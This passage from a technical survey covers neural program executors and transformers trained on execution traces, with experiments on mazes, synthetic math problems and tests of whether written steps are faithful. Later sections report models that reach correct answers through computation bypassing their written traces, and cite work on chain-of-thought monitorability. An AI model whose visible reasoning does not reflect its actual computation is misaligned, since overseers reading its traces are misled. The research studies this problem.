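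The researchers have eight proofs that extracted controllers match the reference programs on all valid inputs. The programs include multiplication and an interpreter that can run any Turing machine over a binary alphabet. The language model GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, and the researchers checked them. The proofs apply to the extracted tables. Extending them to the neural networks requires an assumption about hidden states in unrecorded runs, for example that they will always fit the extracted groups. Someone who only wants a correct program can avoid this assumption by running the table instead of the network.

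### Whether information can move elsewhere

An executor with a restricted state might still keep a count through its choice of procedures. Fox and colleagues note that procedures can imitate any finite memory if there is one for each memory state. A model that calls "sweep 1", then "sweep 2", and so on would be counting this way.

A recursive BUBBLE could also keep count through its arguments, by passing a number to each new call and adding one every time, or through the scratch pad, by leaving marks in an unused cell. Both methods appear in the trace, so comparing it with the reference trace would expose them unless the reference program does the same. They are a risk mainly when a tester compares only final answers, or when the training method lets the network choose its calls or writes.

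A reference program that itself passes growing numbers is a harder case. In the combinatory NPI, quicksort saves the ends of each unsorted segment on an explicit stack and loads them later. The core never receives these numbers, so they don't affect its check, but someone must still verify the save and load operations. In the discrete graph executor, one operation adds 1, so a count could build up in the numbers. The count could affect a state only by changing which edge has the best number, and the case check already covers both the operation and the effect of the mark.

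When controllers have an unlimited scratch pad, knowing all their states does not give a general way to choose a test length. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take any two such controllers and compute an input length at which agreement guarantees agreement on all longer inputs. The earlier bound of $n + m - 1$ steps applies when the tester can present any sequence of observations. With a scratch pad, what a controller reads depends on what it wrote before, and determining whether a particular sequence ever occurs can be as hard as deciding whether a program halts.

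A tester can bypass the pad and compare the two transition tables for all sequences of observations. If the tables agree, the controllers behave identically on every pad. But a correct controller can fail this test, because the tables may differ only on sequences that never occur in practice. Papazov and colleagues instead matched each extracted state to a phase of the algorithm and proved by induction that the match holds after every step.

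### What the restrictions cost

| Design | Carried from step to step | Supplied by the designers | Needed for a general proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical procedures | Procedure names and counters | The number of procedures, and some marked calls in the 2018 version | Every observation at every count |
| Combinatory NPI | A small LSTM state within one template | Templates, conditions and the programs that use them | The core on all yes-or-no sequences, and each detector |
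| Discrete graph executor | One state per node and edge, plus numbers | The correct states at every step, and the operations on numbers | Every combination of states and messages |
| Extracted controller | One state from a finite table | The reads, writes and moves of a reference program | An induction over the phases of the algorithm |

The evidence is mixed on whether restricted states make training harder, and the difficulty seems to arise mostly when the traces do not supply the states. With hints, the discrete graph executor trained in under an hour on one GPU, but without them it never fully learned breadth-first search. The controllers with probabilities learned binary arithmetic, but Papazov and colleagues could not get them to fit even small training sets of decimal problems, although the unrestricted version learned these.

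The restriction seems to have helped the combinatory NPI. When Xiao and colleagues trained it from rewards, without traces, it learned three templates in 91 of 100 runs. A recursive NPI that had to learn separate programs for two sets of tasks never succeeded. But the combinatory NPI needed a carefully ordered series of practice tasks. Without that series or extra practice on its weak points, it succeeded in only 7 runs.

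Designers need to know the algorithm to supply the states. They must decide which facts a node may remember, and an omission can make the correct algorithm impossible to express. Mylonas and Spyropoulos accepted the same drawback in their insertion-sort executor, which adapts the discrete design. In the extreme case, the designers specify nearly everything. For a breadth-first search with two node states, writing the transition table by hand would take less work than training a network to reproduce it.

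Some tasks may have no small set of states. The discrete graph executor takes one neighbour's message at a time, so it cannot average over a node's neighbours in a single step, and some algorithms in CLRS-30 need steps that it cannot express. In NanoCraft, the size and position of the building must stay visible throughout because a procedure has nowhere to store them. Fox and colleagues suggest that adding a recurrent state would make their procedures more expressive, but it would also bring back a memory that the traces do not record.

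## Transformers trained to write execution traces

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, can execute an algorithm by writing its steps as text. It produces one token (a word, a number or a symbol) at a time and can use all the text so far to produce the next. It lacks an LSTM's recurrent state, but information can still pass between steps without appearing in the text, because the network can use the vectors it computed for earlier tokens when it computes later ones.

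### Stored activations in place of a recurrent state

A transformer computes a vector for every token in each of its layers. If $x_t^{(0)}$ encodes the token at position $t$, layer $\ell$ computes

$$x_t^{(\ell)} = F_\ell\left(x_1^{(\ell-1)}, \ldots, x_t^{(\ell-1)}\right)$$

so each token draws on the vectors of all earlier tokens from the layer below. The top layer's vector determines the next token. These vectors, called activations, remain available as the text grows. A small transformer with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers has more than 9,000 of them per token, whereas the NPI's core carries 1,024 numbers in all.

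The training objective does not specify a correct value for any of a transformer's activations, just as it does not for $h$. A transformer could also learn the invented rule B, which ends a sweep after six calls, by looking back and counting the calls it has written. As with an LSTM, traces of short sweeps would not reveal this.

The comparison with an LSTM fails for long computations. An LSTM can update $h$ a thousand times without emitting anything informative. In a transformer, information moves up one layer each time one vector draws on another, so an unwritten chain of computation can't have more steps than the network has layers. To continue the chain, the network has to write a token, which then becomes input to the first layer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) therefore describes written steps as where a transformer records partial results that later computation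 can use.

Resetting a transformer's activations also has little effect, because the text determines them. A tester who deleted them and ran the same text through the network again would get the same values, apart from rounding. No state drifts through repeated updates, although a longer text can still contain combinations of tokens and distances that were rare or absent in training.

The transformer has an opportunity for shortcuts that the NPI lacks, because it can see the whole problem at every step and its answer is just more text, with no scratch pad executing what it writes. The answer may therefore come from a computation that bypasses the trace, as in the graph executor whose vectors decoded to a sorted list before the steps had finished.

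Experiments with meaningless text show that such unwritten computation can be useful. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), who replaced the written steps with repeated filler tokens. The model lost little accuracy at finding three numbers with a given sum, a task whose parts can run in parallel. Filler did not seem to replace steps that depend on one another, which we would expect from the limit on depth.

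### Models trained on code execution

*Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) dates this line of work to 2021, when researchers trained transformers to predict the lines a Python function visits and the values it computes. *CWM* (2025) describes Code World Model, an open language model trained on such traces at a large scale. *Debugging code world models* (2026) explains the trace format. Each step gives the executed statement and the value of each variable afterward, with two dots in place of any value that has not changed. The text contains the program's state, but the model may have to look back many steps to find a value.

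Code World Model predicted what a function returns more accurately when it reasoned in ordinary language than when it wrote the full trace. On the CruxEval benchmark of short Python functions, it got 94% of outputs right with reasoning and 88% with full traces, but reasoning took more than twice as many tokens.

*What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025) measures how accurately models predict the steps of execution. A model that added each step to a growing history predicted the full state of the variables correctly in 86.4% of cases, while one that kept rewriting a self-contained description of the current state reached 96.3%. Graph executors that discard their old vectors have a similar advantage, although both models here wrote their states as text.

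Other models in the same work learned to skip several lines and write only the state after them. They predicted which line would run next with 95.1% accuracy, compared with 99.5% for models that wrote every line. The models that skipped lines must have computed the effect of many of those lines without writing them, or used some regularity that made this unnecessary.

### Search traces in mazes

Search algorithms offer a stricter test because a program can check every step. *Beyond A\** (2024) introduced Searchformer, a transformer trained to write the steps of A\*, a search algorithm that explores the most promising position first. Models trained on these traces found optimal plans more often than a larger model trained only on solutions, and they used a tenth as many training sequences.

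Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, asked whether the traces such models write are correct. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on mazes of 30 by 30 cells. Each training example contained a maze, the A\* trace and a path to the goal. Each line of the trace either adds a cell to the list of cells to explore or closes one, and gives that cell's coordinates and two costs. A checker replays these operations and rejects the whole trace if, for example, it enters a wall, closes a cell that was never on the list, or leads to a path other than the one the model gives.

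In one experiment, the training traces had between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens, and the test mazes included some whose reference traces were longer.

| Length of the reference trace | Correct paths | Share of correct paths with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000 to 3,500 | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500 to 4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000 to 4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

A single bad token can invalidate a trace, so some decline with length is unavoidable. If every token had the same risk of error, the share of valid traces would fall from 87.9% on familiar lengths to roughly 78% in the longest group, taking the middle of each range as the typical length. The observed share was only 51.8%, so individual steps probably also became less reliable.

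Valmeekam and colleagues then gave every training maze a trace from another maze but kept the maze's own correct path. A model trained on these swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet it solved 83.3% of new mazes of the training type. A model trained on correct traces solved 79.9%, and one trained on paths alone solved 10.0%. On a second maze type, with randomly placed walls, the model trained on swapped traces solved 89.1% and the model trained on correct traces solved 56.2%.

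The improvement over training on paths alone evidently did not come from the meaning of the traces. It is still unclear why irrelevant traces helped so much. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that the extra tokens act as a learned addition to the prompt that makes the problem easier for the model.

Further training that rewarded correct paths could make valid traces rarer. On mazes with random walls, it raised the first model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On the other maze type, that share stayed at about 98%.

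### Grade-school mathematics with a checkable trace

Puduppully and colleagues, whose team included two of the maze researchers, repeated the comparison on iGSM, a collection of synthetic word problems. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea, each salt marsh has three more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs the marsh contains. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so results start again from 0 after 22. The reference trace computes 18 ilea per manatee, 21 manatees, 21 glands per manatee, 21 + 18 = 16 organs per manatee, and 21 × 16 = 14 organs in the marsh.

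The quantities each step needs are known from the generator, so the checker can test whether the trace uses only names it has already defined, takes the right inputs at each step, does the arithmetic correctly and ends with the quantity in the question. It does not check how a step combines its inputs, so a few traces pass even though they multiply the wrong pairs.

The researchers trained transformers of 124 million parameters on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23. The models differed only in their training traces. Some learned from other problems' traces. For others, the researchers shuffled together all the tokens in the first 10% to 100% of each trace's sentences. Another model learned to answer without a trace.

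| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%, because a product is zero if any factor is zero. Scores of 15% to 18% therefore show little or no ability.

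### What the altered traces show

The model trained on other problems' traces answered 82% of familiar problems correctly without writing any valid traces. This average comes largely from short problems, since 72% of the test set had seven operations or fewer. The model solved almost every problem with up to four operations, but only 30% of problems with 11 operations and 20% of problems with 15.

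The model without traces did better, at 87.6%. Irrelevant traces therefore gave no benefit here, unlike in the mazes. The model that scored 82% probably computed short answers directly from the problem, without using the trace it wrote.

That method failed on longer problems. At 20 operations, the model trained on correct traces still answered 83.3% of problems correctly, while the models trained with irrelevant traces or none scored close to what always answering zero would achieve. In this experiment, the content of the traces was therefore essential for generalising to harder problems. This finding is as important as the one about invalid traces, and Puduppully and colleagues give the two similar weight in their discussion.

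The researchers suggest that the mazes gave a different result because an unfamiliar type of maze has a different layout on the same grid, while a longer iGSM problem needs more operations that depend on one another. If those operations exceed what the layers can do in one pass, the model has to write intermediate results. The gradual decline between 5 and 15 operations fits this explanation, but the researchers did not vary the number of layers to test it.

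The shuffled traces support the same view. With the first 30% of sentences shuffled, the model solved 75% of problems with 15 operations, while the model without traces solved 25%. None of its traces passed the checker, but most of their content was intact. In the manatee example, this shuffling affects only the sentences that compute 18 and 21. The later sentences repeat both numbers when they use them, so the model can still build on the written results. When the researchers shuffled half the sentences or more, the advantage on harder problems disappeared.

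### Invalid traces behind correct answers

Even the model trained only on correct traces wrote invalid ones on harder problems. At 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. The shares were similar in a second training run and in a run twice as long, although accuracy at 23 operations differed by about ten percentage points between two runs with the same settings.

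Most of the errors are too ordinary to suggest a hidden method. Of the 750 traces at 23 operations that were invalid but reached the correct answer, 352 did not parse, often because of a notation mistake such as an undefined symbol. Another 377 used a wrong quantity as an input. In 234 of these, the wrong quantity or the result had the right value anyway, and in 119 the model later multiplied the error by zero. The written numbers could still lead to the correct answer in these cases, so there is no need to assume that the model found it another way.

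In the researchers' counts at 23 operations, the answer was correct in 94% of cases with a valid trace and 32% of cases with an invalid one. Checking the trace was therefore a good way to predict errors, even though a correct answer had become weak evidence that the trace was valid.

In every training problem, the question is about the one quantity that no other quantity depends on, so a model can write the correct trace either by working towards the question or by working towards that last quantity. In another test, the researchers separated these two rules by asking about a different quantity in the same text. The share of correct answers whose traces computed something unnecessary rose from 0.4% to 3.7% on problems generated with 20 operations, and from 1.3% to 9.6% when the problems contained more irrelevant facts. Most of the unnecessary steps belonged to the calculation for the original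 question, so the model had mostly, but not completely, learned to follow the question.

### Changing a written step

A valid trace is faithful only if changing a step that should matter changes what follows accordingly. Foutter and colleagues state a strict version of this condition for their driving models. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the vehicle must turn right, and the original camera image must not be able to restore the old action through another route.

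Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, applied the test to three-layer transformers trained on short calculations modulo 97. A typical example is 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. Write $e_1$ for the problem, $e_2$ for the written step and $\hat{f}(e_1, e_2)$ for the model's answer. The two extremes are

$$\hat{f}(e_1, e_2) = \text{value of } e_2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \hat{f}(e_1, e_2) = \text{value of } e_1$$

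If a tester changes the middle step to 30 − 19, a model of the first kind answers 11, while a model of the second kind, which skips the step, still answers 96. On unaltered examples, both write the same text and have the same training loss.

The models learned to use the written step when trained on examples without errors. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simpler rules, since getting the answer from the written step takes one operation instead of the two needed to get it from the problem. When they made the written step harder to compute from the problem, the models kept using it despite more errors in the training data. This is encouraging for training on recorded executions, which contain few such errors, but the experiments used very small networks and a single intermediate step.

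The researchers corrupted some problems and some middle steps but kept the correct final answers. The models stayed faithful to the middle step up to a certain rate of corrupted steps. Above that rate, they increasingly ignored the step, because the problem had become the better predictor of the answer. Training on another problem's trace is an extreme case, because that trace does not help predict the answer.

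The length of training also mattered. When 1% of problems and 10% of middle steps contained errors, a model first used the written step and later learned to skip it. Between these stages, it gave almost equal probability to every answer when the problem and the step disagreed. Such a model uses both sources, so changing the step alters its answer without producing the one the step implies. A tester should therefore check whether the new answer follows from the altered step, not only whether the answer changed.

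The choice of which step to change also matters, because a faithful model's answer should stay the same if the changed number is later multiplied by zero. In iGSM, a step may also need several earlier results and a fact from the problem, so a fair test must give the model access to the problem. Puduppully and colleagues did not run such a test and state that they did not measure whether the traces were faithful.

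Finding a step in a network's activations is not enough to show that the network computed it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a language model's activations while it reread its own analyses of computer code. The probes could usually detect whether an analysis contained a particular step, but classifiers given only the text did about as well. Because the step was part of the model's input, the probes could not show whether the model had computed it or only read it.

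Changing the text of a step also cannot show what the activations carry separately from the text, because it changes the activations at that step and later ones. The closest equivalent to transplanting a recurrent state would be to keep the written steps and replace their stored activations with those from another problem that produced identical steps. If the model then continued as it would for the other problem, the activations must have carried information that the written steps did not.
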